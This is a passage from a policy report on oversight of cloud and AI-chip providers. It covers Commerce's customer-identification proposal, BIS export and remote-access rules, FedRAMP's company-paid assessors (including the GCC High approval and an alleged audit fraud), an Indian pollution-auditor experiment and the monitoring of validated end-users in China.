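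Commerce also budgeted only $409,200 to review 500 notifications. At its stated hourly rate, that pays for 4,000 hours, or about two officials for a year, which is enough to read the notifications but not to investigate many of them.

Some commenters warned that foreign customers would move to providers based outside the United States. The Commerce Department would have to consider competitive harm before imposing a special measure, but the basic identity check would apply regardless of its effect on trade.

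i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected on privacy grounds. It had "grave concerns" about the rule's effect on internet users who value the security of their personal data, and thought the rule would ultimately harm national security. Commerce had addressed privacy law in the proposal, after commenters raised it in 2021. It said that laws such as the European Union's either did not protect the information or allowed an exception for it. It also proposed that providers restrict access to the records, for example by encrypting them. This answers the legal point and reduces the risk of leaks, but it does not address the complaint that many honest customers would have to hand over their details so that officials could find a few dishonest ones.

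The most damaging objection is that the checks would not work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective. Earlier commenters had said that malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity verification. One obvious way is to use a shell company, which has no real business and can hide its owner. Another is to keep each owner's share below the 25 percent threshold. If five people each own 20 percent of a company, the provider has to identify one of them only if it realises that person controls the company.

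Commerce lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, so it could not show that they would exceed the costs. The better argument for identity checks is that they make attacks harder. A hacker who now needs an email address and a working payment method would also need a plausible company, and would leave more traces in obtaining one.

Foreign resellers are also hard for American officials to reach, so Commerce proposed to work through the provider. This resembles Van Loo's example of the oil company and its drilling contractor, because the reseller needs the provider's service and so has reason to comply. But the provider must be willing to lose the reseller's business, which may be substantial if the reseller is large.

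### What happened when researchers posed as customers

In its announcement of the proposal, BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the Commerce Department noted that other industries already had similar know-your-customer duties. Researchers have tested how well one of these industries, the agents who set up companies and sell them to clients, performs those duties. International standards require that each company be traceable to its real owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, sets the standards and rates how well countries comply.

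In *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013) described how they had obtained clearance from a university ethics board and then posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies confidentially. Across the full project, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries, according to their research report, *Global Shell Games*.

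In *Global Shell Games*, a blog post about the project, Sharman (2014) explained that the team invented 21 customers, each of whom asked an agent by email what identity documents the customer would have to provide. Some customers looked harmless, while others looked like corrupt officials, money launderers or financiers of terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money if the agent would waive the documents. The team assigned the emails to agents at random so it could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the emails.

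About half of the replies did not ask for certified photo identification, and about a quarter did not ask for any. Agents mostly treated suspicious customers much like ordinary ones, although they were warier of possible terrorist financing. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that agents complied less often when the customer offered to pay a premium. Agents were less likely to reply to a customer who looked corrupt, but those who did reply were also less likely to follow the rules. Mentioning international law made no significant difference, but agents in the United States took more notice when an email falsely claimed that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the standards.

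Agents in tax havens followed the rules much more closely than agents in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) also found less compliance in OECD countries, using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Sharman found that a country's FATF rating had almost no relation to what its agents did.

For cloud services, that mismatch with the official ratings is the most worrying result, because Commerce would have judged providers largely by their annual attestations and written programmes. Like laws, written programmes may not describe what happens when a customer gets in touch. The experiment also casts doubt on letting providers match their checks to the risk, since most agents did not respond to obvious risk. If a modest premium could weaken an agent's checks, a customer who wants to rent thousands of AI chips would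 tempt a provider even more.

The results suggest that naming a domestic agency with a reputation for enforcement has more effect than citing international rules. For Commerce's rules to have a similar effect, cloud providers would have to expect it to investigate. The results don't suggest that foreign resellers would necessarily be worse at checking than American ones. A buyer who can obtain an anonymous company can present it to a cloud provider as a genuine customer, so failed checks by the firms that set up companies make the provider's own checks harder.

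Cloud providers may do better because they can watch an account for as long as it stays open and cut it off, while an agent sells a company and may have little further contact with it. Officials could also supervise four dominant providers far more easily than thousands of agents. The figures may exaggerate how lax the agents were, because the researchers only made enquiries. An agent who didn't mention documents in a first email might have asked for them before completing a sale, and some who never replied may have been refusing.

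Commerce could adopt the researchers' method by having officials pose as customers and try to open accounts with providers and resellers. This would test the checks directly and cost little. The proposal provides for assessments and audits but does not mention test purchases.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor withdrawn the 2024 proposal, which AGORA still lists as proposed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for the duties concerning resellers and AI training, but the basic identity check is based on Trump's own 2021 order. Meanwhile, AI companies have started verifying some users of their restricted models, and Commerce has added customer checks to its chip export rules.

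It did so first for China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to send advanced AI chips there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the American exporter must certify, among other conditions, that the Chinese recipient will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also describe those procedures and list the remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

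To check claims about the chips, BIS requires an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States. BIS's summary of the conditions lists no comparable outside check of customer screening, though BIS says it will routinely confirm what exporters certify. Confirming the screening would mean obtaining records from a data centre in China, where American officials have previously struggled to carry out inspections.

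BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the US that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 processors, and linked data centres count as one. An operator that takes on such customers after its chips arrive must also get a licence. Operators that already had such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days to get one.

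Since the licence requirement depends on what a company knows, a company that asks few questions might never learn that it needs a licence. A BIS rule therefore requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. The rule also formally rescinded the AI diffusion framework and restored the earlier licence requirements, which cover the Gulf states.

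The November rule applies to chips that go abroad, so a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre inside the United States appears to fall outside it. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap by letting the government control a foreign person's remote use of American technology as it controls a physical export. According to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Senator McCormick's office, 2025), the 2018 export control law does not explicitly address remote access.

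The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate then sent the bill to its banking committee. Another tracker, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, lists 13 January 2026 as the date of the last action. If the bill becomes law, BIS could require a licence for the remote access itself, and a cloud provider would have to know who its customer was to tell whether it needed one.

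## Security assessors paid by the companies they assess

The laboratories that test AI chips bound for China are not allowed to have a financial interest in the deal, but FedRAMP has no such rule for its assessors, which the cloud company chooses and pays. In June 2026 FedRAMP renamed these firms from "third-party assessment organisations" to "independent assessors", according to DWT's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rules, but cloud companies still pay them.

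### The agency route

For most of FedRAMP's history, a cloud company could enter the program through either a single agency that wanted to use its service or a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP.

On the agency route, the company first had to find a sponsor. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that several companies described this as difficult. The company wrote a security plan describing its system and safeguards, and hired an assessor that FedRAMP recognised. The assessor tested the safeguards, tried to break into the system and reported its findings, with a recommendation on whether FedRAMP should approve the service. The company then wrote a plan, with dates, for fixing the weaknesses the assessor had found.

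Officials at the sponsoring agency read all of this. According to FedRAMP's *Authorization*, an archived guide to the route, they could send the assessor back for more tests, for instance if it had not checked whether the service encrypted federal data. If they accepted the remaining risk, a senior official signed an "authority to operate", which covered only that agency's data.

FedRAMP looked at the package last, in what it calls a "cursory review", to check that the documents were complete and listed every weakness consistently. It then marked the service as authorised on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public website where agencies look for cloud products. Any other agency could request the package, decide whether it accepted the risk and sign its own authority to operate without repeating the tests. A service could appear on the Marketplace much earlier, as "in process", once a sponsor had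 agreed to work with the company.

The cloud company therefore paid the assessor, while the people who relied on the assessor's report paid it nothing. FedRAMP (2017) presented this to agencies as an advantage, telling them that sponsoring a service brought no additional expense because the company paid for the assessment and prepared the documents, which left the agency in "review mode". Agencies did spend money on reviewing, however. Those that gave GAO estimates put the cost of sponsoring one service at $12,000 to $706,000. One cloud company put its assessor's bill alone at about $367,000.

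The sponsor relied on the assessor's tests, FedRAMP relied on the sponsor's judgment of the risk, and later agencies relied on both. Under the 2017 guide, officials on the board's route reviewed a package for completeness, accuracy and acceptable risk, but on the agency route FedRAMP reviewed it only for completeness. By April 2023 FedRAMP had approved 300 services and the 24 largest agencies had issued 1,478 authorizations to use them, an average of nearly five per service, so one weak assessment could mislead several agencies.

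### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data, including material whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. In March 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported how FedRAMP came to approve it. It drew on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors.

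Microsoft hired an assessor, and the Justice Department, as sponsor, carried out its own review. In early 2020 the department's deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved the product and soon deployed it across the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April.

FedRAMP's review should have been cursory, but its staff had started reading packages more closely after GAO found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor. They noticed that Microsoft had not supplied data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires data to be encrypted in transit, and without the diagrams its reviewers could not tell whether Microsoft was doing this properly.

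Microsoft said that drawing a diagram for every service in GCC High was too challenging, so FedRAMP's reviewers asked for just one, covering the email service Exchange Online. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where along the data's path encryption happened. FedRAMP then sent a template with the level of detail it wanted. Microsoft's diagrams never reached that level, and the review never moved beyond email. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided the information that Microsoft would not.

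John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the programme, told ProPublica that the requests were a "rock fetching exercise" because FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings, so something was always missing. That could explain a bad first attempt, but hardly three years of them after FedRAMP had supplied a template. People familiar with Microsoft's technology gave a simpler explanation, that the company had built its cloud on decades-old software and its own engineers struggled to map it.

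#### What the assessors told FedRAMP in private

Coalfire and then Kratos assessed GCC High for Microsoft. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment. Kratos's official report still recommended the product.

FedRAMP knew that assessors depended on their clients, so it had encouraged them to share privately any criticism they were unwilling to put to the client or write in a report. People who had worked with the programme said this revealed problems that the government might otherwise never have heard about, but they conceded that it undermined the point of having independent assessors. An agency that read only the official report would not see the private criticism.

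Kratos denies the story. It told ProPublica that it would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet, that Microsoft had submitted every diagram FedRAMP required, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. Coalfire declined to respond. Microsoft said it knew of no private channel and saw no need for one. GSA did not answer questions about the channel, but said assessors should record concerns as formal findings so the company can fix them. It also said FedRAMP's system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who behave professionally.

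The claim about the assessors' doubts comes from one anonymous former official, so it is weaker than the documented parts of the story. But FedRAMP did act as if Kratos had been too soft, and put the firm on a corrective action plan. Under such a plan, a firm promises to fix a failure by a set date, and officials accept that promise instead of immediately revoking its status. According to the former reviewer, FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed back harder on Microsoft. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors extra training.

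ProPublica had earlier reported that Microsoft hired Kratos for both the initial approvals and the annual assessments that follow. An assessor that blocks its client's first approval also loses the yearly work.

#### From rejection to approval

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. FedRAMP had approved GCC some years earlier. The White House's chief information security officer called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director. After the call, Conrad believed he had support for holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else.

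That October Conrad told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending its review of GCC High. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions, but still did not have the diagrams. He said Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted approval.

Microsoft and the Justice Department both objected. At a meeting with Conrad in December 2023, Bergin said that Justice and the assessor had already reviewed GCC High and that FedRAMP should essentially accept their findings. Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, backed him and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended.

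Bergin later made the argument more fully to ProPublica. He said that FedRAMP approves the assessors, so if it doesn't accept their answers, it should raise the matter with them and not with the company they assessed. He had a point, because a programme that accredits assessors and then repeats their work saves little effort, and if FedRAMP distrusted Kratos, it also had reason to recheck every other service Kratos had assessed. But if FedRAMP had deferred as he wished, nobody would have been left to notice a mistake that both the assessor and the sponsor had made.

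The Justice Department was also no longer a detached reviewer, because it had been using GCC High for almost four years and could not easily leave. If hackers had broken in before FedRAMP approved the product, Rogers would have been the official who had allowed its use. FedRAMP's route treats the sponsor as a check on the assessor, but the sponsor is also the customer, and once it has deployed the product it needs the approval nearly as much as the seller does. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. The company said there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the decisions on GCC High, and that she stood by her department's evaluation.

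Meanwhile the product kept spreading, because agencies could use it during FedRAMP's review. Other agencies took Justice's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards. Microsoft sold it to defence contractors, including Boeing, as meeting the Pentagon's requirement for FedRAMP-standard cloud services. When the stalemate became known, some contractors worried that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask what was happening.

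In the summer of 2024 FedRAMP hired a permanent director, Pete Waterman, who restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence. It got through only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found problems it called "fundamental" to managing risk, including how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. The team's summary reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

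According to the same summary, refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High, so the team judged it a "better value" to approve the product anyway, with conditions for continued oversight. FedRAMP did so on 26 December 2024. In an attached report, it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to review the package carefully. FedRAMP had often approved services with conditions, but it had seldom approved one that its own reviewers said they could not assess.

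#### How much the case proves

Microsoft replied to ProPublica's article the day it appeared. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026) wrote for the company that "flawed reporting" was undermining confidence in FedRAMP, and that GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. He added that approval with dated plans for remaining weaknesses was standard practice. He is right about the dated plans, but "exhaustive" is hard to reconcile with a final review that covered two services. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, had never received the team's critical findings, and had since met the conditions of its approval. When the reporters read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".

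GSA did not answer written questions about GCC High. It said FedRAMP had undergone significant reforms since 2020, and that the programme's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. A 2024 White House memorandum had called for more, including rigorous reviews of companies' encryption. Agencies are also badly placed to judge security themselves. Several told GAO that they lacked the money and staff to sponsor services, and if FedRAMP only passes on information that agencies have no time to analyse, the government is relying on the assessor the company paid.

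The case does not prove that GCC High is insecure. The 2023 hackers broke into a different product, and ProPublica reported no breach of GCC High. But officials said repeatedly in writing that they could not tell whether it was secure, which is what certification is supposed to establish. The Justice Department learned only in 2025, from reporters, that Microsoft used China-based engineers to service its systems.

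### Deceiving the assessor

Microsoft's assessors allegedly knew they had not seen enough. A company may also stage what its assessors see, so that they believe they have seen everything. Federal prosecutors say this happened with a cloud platform that the US Army and other agencies used.

A grand jury indicted a former senior manager in December 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), she falsely claimed between March 2020 and at least November 2021 that the platform met FedRAMP's highest security level, despite repeated warnings that it lacked required access controls, logging and monitoring. She allegedly hid deficiencies from the assessors during the 2020 and 2021 audits and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state in tests and demonstrations. Prosecutors also say she misled the Army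 into sponsoring the platform for a Defense Department approval. She is charged with two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit.

The court papers do not name the company, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified it as Accenture Federal Services. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government's attention. The defendant has pleaded not guilty, and the case had apparently not reached a verdict by late 2026.

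If the allegations are true, two rounds of audits missed the problem and the company's own report exposed it. Changing who paid the assessors would not have helped much, because prosecutors describe the assessors as victims of the fraud. A second team arriving unannounced might have seen the system in its ordinary state. The prosecution may also deter other managers. But the government can prosecute only lies that someone discovers, and proving fraud is harder than showing that an assessment was careless.

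### An experiment with pollution auditors

It is difficult to test whether FedRAMP assessors are lenient because their clients pay them, since nobody knows the true security of each service. Leniency is easier to test in pollution audits, because a second person can measure the pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that used this approach with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

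Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and send a report to the factory and the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. Factories could still buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of collecting and analysing the samples for most factories, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

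The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a new system. Under it:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
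- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also secretly repeated some of those auditors' readings, which let them compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they looked compliant without standing out. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, although they were largely the same people. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so it did not come from hiring more honest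 auditors.

The factories then polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, a modest reduction relative to the usual spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so accurate reports gave those factories the most reason to cut pollution.

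The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could accept the higher pay and still take a bribe. With re-checks alone, auditors that wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment at the old price would not have covered the cost of real measurements. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped, but it came from comparing the two years, not from random assignment. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

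### What FedRAMP has and lacks

FedRAMP has almost none of the changes that Gujarat tested:

| Feature of the experiment | FedRAMP under its 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of assessors | No. The cloud company chooses. |
| Payment from a central fund | No. The cloud company pays. |
| Unannounced re-checks of a random sample | No. An accreditation body reviews each assessor every year, and FedRAMP reads the packages. |
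| Higher pay for accuracy | No. Poor work can lead to a corrective action plan or revocation. |

FedRAMP does have stronger versions of the safeguards that Gujarat had before the experiment. Under rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation inspects each assessor every year and fully reassesses it every two years. An assessor that has advised on a service must wait two years before assessing that service, to keep it from judging its own advice. FedRAMP permanently bars a firm after revoking its recognition twice. Assessments must be free of influence from "provider demands", but the rule does not say how officials would detect such influence.

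To keep its recognition, an assessor must complete at least two assessments every two years, a rule that may work against the others. It keeps out firms that have lost their skills, but an assessor whose strictness drives clients away could lose its status along with its income.

Gujarat's results should worry FedRAMP, but they do not show that American assessors falsify three in ten results. A FedRAMP assessment costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and nobody has suggested that firms sell them without doing any tests. FedRAMP's staff also read the reports, whereas Gujarat's regulator had given up on its auditors' reports as useless. Documented complaints about American assessors are more often about competence. FedRAMP said in a proposal to change its training rules that assessors persistently submitted work that fell short on documentation and on the accuracy and completeness of testing.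 The assessors complained that training junior staff cost too much. The proposal added a practical exam for penetration testers, but it also cut required annual training from 32 hours to 24 and dropped the certificates that junior assessors needed.

Paying assessors centrally would need a new source of money, because assessing 100 services at $367,000 each would cost nearly $37 million and FedRAMP's annual budget is $10 million. The programme could instead charge companies a fee and pay the assessors itself. Companies would still bear the cost, but an assessor's income would no longer depend on its client's satisfaction. The law seems to allow this. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, Congress expects the programme itself to judge cloud services and allows it to use independent assessors to help. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), companies with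 an entry-level certificate can already have FedRAMP do the yearly assessment instead of a private firm.

Random re-checks would be cheaper, since officials could re-test a few safeguards at a sample of companies. But security assessments used to consist largely of prose, and a second assessor can disagree with prose without proving the first one wrong. FedRAMP's new "20x" route replaces much of the prose with measurable indicators, many of which a machine can check. This makes a security assessment more like a pollution reading, so a false one is easier to expose.

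Under the new route, FedRAMP also tells assessors to inspect the working system as well as the documents, and to report disagreements with the company plainly. But the company puts the assessor's summaries into its own package, and the assessor must check that the company has not altered their meaning. An assessor that stays silent to keep a client could just as easily stay silent about such changes.

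AI companies are already using this system. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to win a full certificate at the middle security level under the new route. OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a pilot certificate at the same level, and Anthropic is among nearly 100 applicants. These certificates cover how a company protects government data, not what its models can do.

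## Monitoring after admission

FedRAMP's assessors return to a certified cloud service once a year, while a validated chip plant has no outside assessor. Officials have five main ways to find out what a certified company does when no assessor is there.

| Instrument | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Goods received, customers, changes of owner | Whatever the company hides or does not know |
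| Record reviews | Contradictions between the company's files and those of its suppliers | Dealings that nobody recorded, and false records that agree with one another |
| Site visits | Whether a machine is in place and running | What happens after the visitor leaves, or at a related company elsewhere |
| Technical scans | Known flaws in the systems that the scan covers | Systems left out of the scan, unknown flaws, deliberate misuse |
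| Unannounced tests | How staff behave when they do not know that officials are watching | Everything except the behaviour tested |

Officials learn most by combining company reports, export filings and site visits. Suppose a validated plant receives ten etching machines and moves one to a sister factory that BIS has not approved. The plant's own report will not mention the move unless a manager discloses it, deliberately or by mistake. Export filings show that ten machines were shipped to the plant, but not where they went afterwards. An official who knows from the filings to expect ten machines can visit the plant, count nine and ask about the tenth.

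The rules of the validated end-user (VEU) programme provide for reports, record reviews and visits. FedRAMP also uses scans, and in 2026 it added a simple test. Neither scheme uses surprise re-checks like those tried in Gujarat.

### GAO's audit of the VEU programme

Post-shipment checks can follow an ordinary licence. For validated plants, Commerce replaced these checks with on-site reviews that it meant to be broader. Officials might, for example, use a plant's order-tracking system to verify its customer list. But GAO found in 2008 that the reviews were discretionary, so a plant could keep its status for years without one.

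Commerce told the auditors it would monitor plants in three ways. Every six months it would review each plant, using public data, the plant's own reports, intelligence assessments and information from its enforcement staff. Once a plant had received its first shipment under the programme, Commerce would also compare export filings with suppliers' data every six months. Depending on the results, the interagency committee that admits plants could decide to send someone to visit. The desk reviews might suggest that a plant was buying more chemicals than it needed, but only a visit could show where the surplus was.

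China could block the visits. In October 2007, the month BIS named the first five validated companies, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce announced that Chinese organisations needed its permission to host foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls. Every validated plant had promised the United States that it would accept reviews, but now it needed the Chinese government's consent to do so. The ministry also asked the US Commerce Department to approve no more plants until the two governments had agreed terms.

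Commerce fell back on a 2004 agreement between the two countries on post-shipment checks. It required Chinese buyers to obtain an End-User Statement from the ministry for goods that officials might want to inspect. The VEU rules did not require these statements, so in April 2008 Commerce asked the five companies to get them voluntarily to make inspections possible. The extra paperwork made the programme less attractive, and some suppliers to one company preferred to keep using ordinary licences.

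Eleven months after admitting the first companies, Commerce had apparently not carried out any on-site reviews. It had asked to conduct one under the 2004 agreement, but the two governments postponed it while they negotiated. Officials had not visited any of the five companies before approving them either, because the committee already knew them from their licensing history.

Commerce also had no settled way of reviewing plants. In April 2008, ten months after launching the programme, it circulated draft procedures for choosing which plants to review. The other departments had still not agreed to them in September, and Commerce would not give GAO a copy. Commerce had no procedures for conducting the reviews, and its export control officer in Beijing told the auditors in March that she did not know how they would work.

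These gaps had not mattered much so far, since there was little to inspect. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any through the programme. One of the others was still upgrading its administrative systems, and the other blamed an industry downturn. But the low use was temporary, and GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the programme in China until it had an agreement and procedures for reviews.

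### Commerce's reply and the agreement with China

Commerce rejected the recommendation. It said that the 2004 agreement covered every export-control inspection in China, that the department already had procedures for selecting plants, and that officials had to tailor each review to the plant. GAO agreed that reviews should be tailored but wanted general procedures as well, so that officials would treat plants consistently. It also objected that the existing procedures were for checking one item against one licence, whereas a validated plant held many items and no licences.

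In December 2008, Mario Mancuso, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), repeated the defence in public. He said that Commerce could inspect facilities in China and had recently done so under the older framework, though he did not say whether validated companies owned those facilities. He argued that the lack of special procedures posed no security risk and only reduced the programme's trade benefits. He also said that Commerce was considering suspension.

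Others in his department seemed more worried. An unnamed Commerce official told The Washington Times that the programme would "either be fixed or ended" before the Bush administration left office on 20 January. Joseph Christoff, who had helped produce the GAO report, said Commerce was now considering the step it had "vigorously disagreed with" three months earlier. Officials close to the dispute said China regarded inspections as an infringement of its sovereignty and feared that accepting them would weaken its campaign for the United States to lift export restrictions altogether. The trade magazine China Business Review reported that BIS had stopped taking new applications in mid-2008 and disbanded the office that coordinated the committee's work.

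The agreement with China came within weeks. Mancuso called it a milestone in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Announces Full Implementation of the Validated End-User Program for China* (2009). The threat of suspension may have helped, because Chinese plants stood to lose a privilege, but negotiations had been under way for months. GAO's main criticism was right, since Commerce ended up needing the agreement it had said it could manage without.

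### Whether anyone held the reviews

GAO later noted that Commerce officials said they had begun on-site reviews under the agreement, but it didn't say how many. The agreement is classified, so outsiders don't know how often officials may visit, how much notice they must give or which parts of a plant they may see. One clue is a published rule, *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users*, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted another Chinese company after the agreement and said it would inform the Chinese Ministry of Commerce if a review was warranted. A surprise visit would therefore depend on the ministry not warning the company.

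Even a full visit covers only one company, so it would not settle the Wisconsin Project's worry about military affiliates. Richard Bitzinger, a former US intelligence analyst, shared that worry and said that technology transferred to China was "basically going into a huge black box" (quoted in Minnick 2009, *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Dual-Use Exports to China*). But he also accepted that almost all trade in such goods relies on trust.

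BIS's annual reports to Congress don't count VEU reviews, although they count similar reviews of companies with special comprehensive licences, the older arrangement for repeated shipments. The *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2009* lists nine reviews of those licences, but its paragraph on the VEU programme mentions only assessments of applicants and two new approvals. The *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2010* lists seven on-site reviews and two desk audits for the older licences, and again none for VEU plants. It also records that BIS withdrew the status of an Indian facility after its owner sold it to a company outside the programme, so officials had learned of at least one change of ownership. The *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2011* no longer names the programme in the heading of its section on special licences, and it lists only one visit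 and one desk audit for the older licences.

BIS may have held VEU reviews without listing them. It could have counted them among the 700 to 900 end-use checks it completed worldwide each year, or left them unpublished because of the classified agreement. Its FAQs mention site visits in the programme's first three years, so some reviews probably took place, but no public record gives their number or findings. As a result, in later disputes about the programme, neither its defenders nor its critics can cite what inspectors found.

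### Ordinary checks in China

Plants outside the VEU programme may not be inspected closely either. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports for checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,600. The rate for sensitive items must be higher, because the total includes ordinary goods that need no licence, but the auditors still thought the number of checks so small that BIS had to make good use of each one.

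BIS often failed to complete its checks. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in its case system, and officials had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, which BIS guidance required within ten days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

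An officer can rate an on-site check favourable, unfavourable or "unverified", which means that something, such as the buyer's refusal to cooperate, prevented a conclusion. An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the buyer on a watch list, so that officials look harder at its next licence application. In 13 cases staff had not added the buyers to the list, and in five they had not opened the preliminary investigation that the guidance called for, so these buyers could go on importing as before.

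BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot send reminders, so supervisors had to open each file to see whether it was overdue. BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to track every check until someone closes it and to report the results to the assistant secretary. It also put the overlooked buyers on the watch list or opened investigations. The same faults would affect reviews of validated plants just as much, because extra visits do little good if nobody reads the reports.

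### Reports from data centres

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its Validated End-User (VEU) programme to foreign data centres in October 2024, it relied more on regular reporting than it had with chip plants. *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the regulation covering both data centres and chip plants, requires routine reports about a chip plant only from re-exporters, companies that ship American goods to it from a third country. They report the quantity, value and type of these goods once a year. A plant may have further duties under its private letter from BIS, but the regulation sets no timetable for them.

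A data centre, by contrast, files its own reports on its chips and customers every six months, and re-exporters that supply it must report just as often. BIS can ask for the underlying records of either kind of facility and inspect them on site.

The shorter interval lets officials hear of problems sooner. If a re-exporter sends a machine to a chip plant on 2 January, it need not report the sale until 15 February of the following year. A chip that reaches a data centre on the same day appears in a report due on 15 July. But someone who rents computing power can do a lot in six months. The regulation also requires a list of only current customers, so a company that opens an account in January and leaves in April might never appear on one. BIS could close this gap by requiring a list of everyone who has used the centre since the last report.

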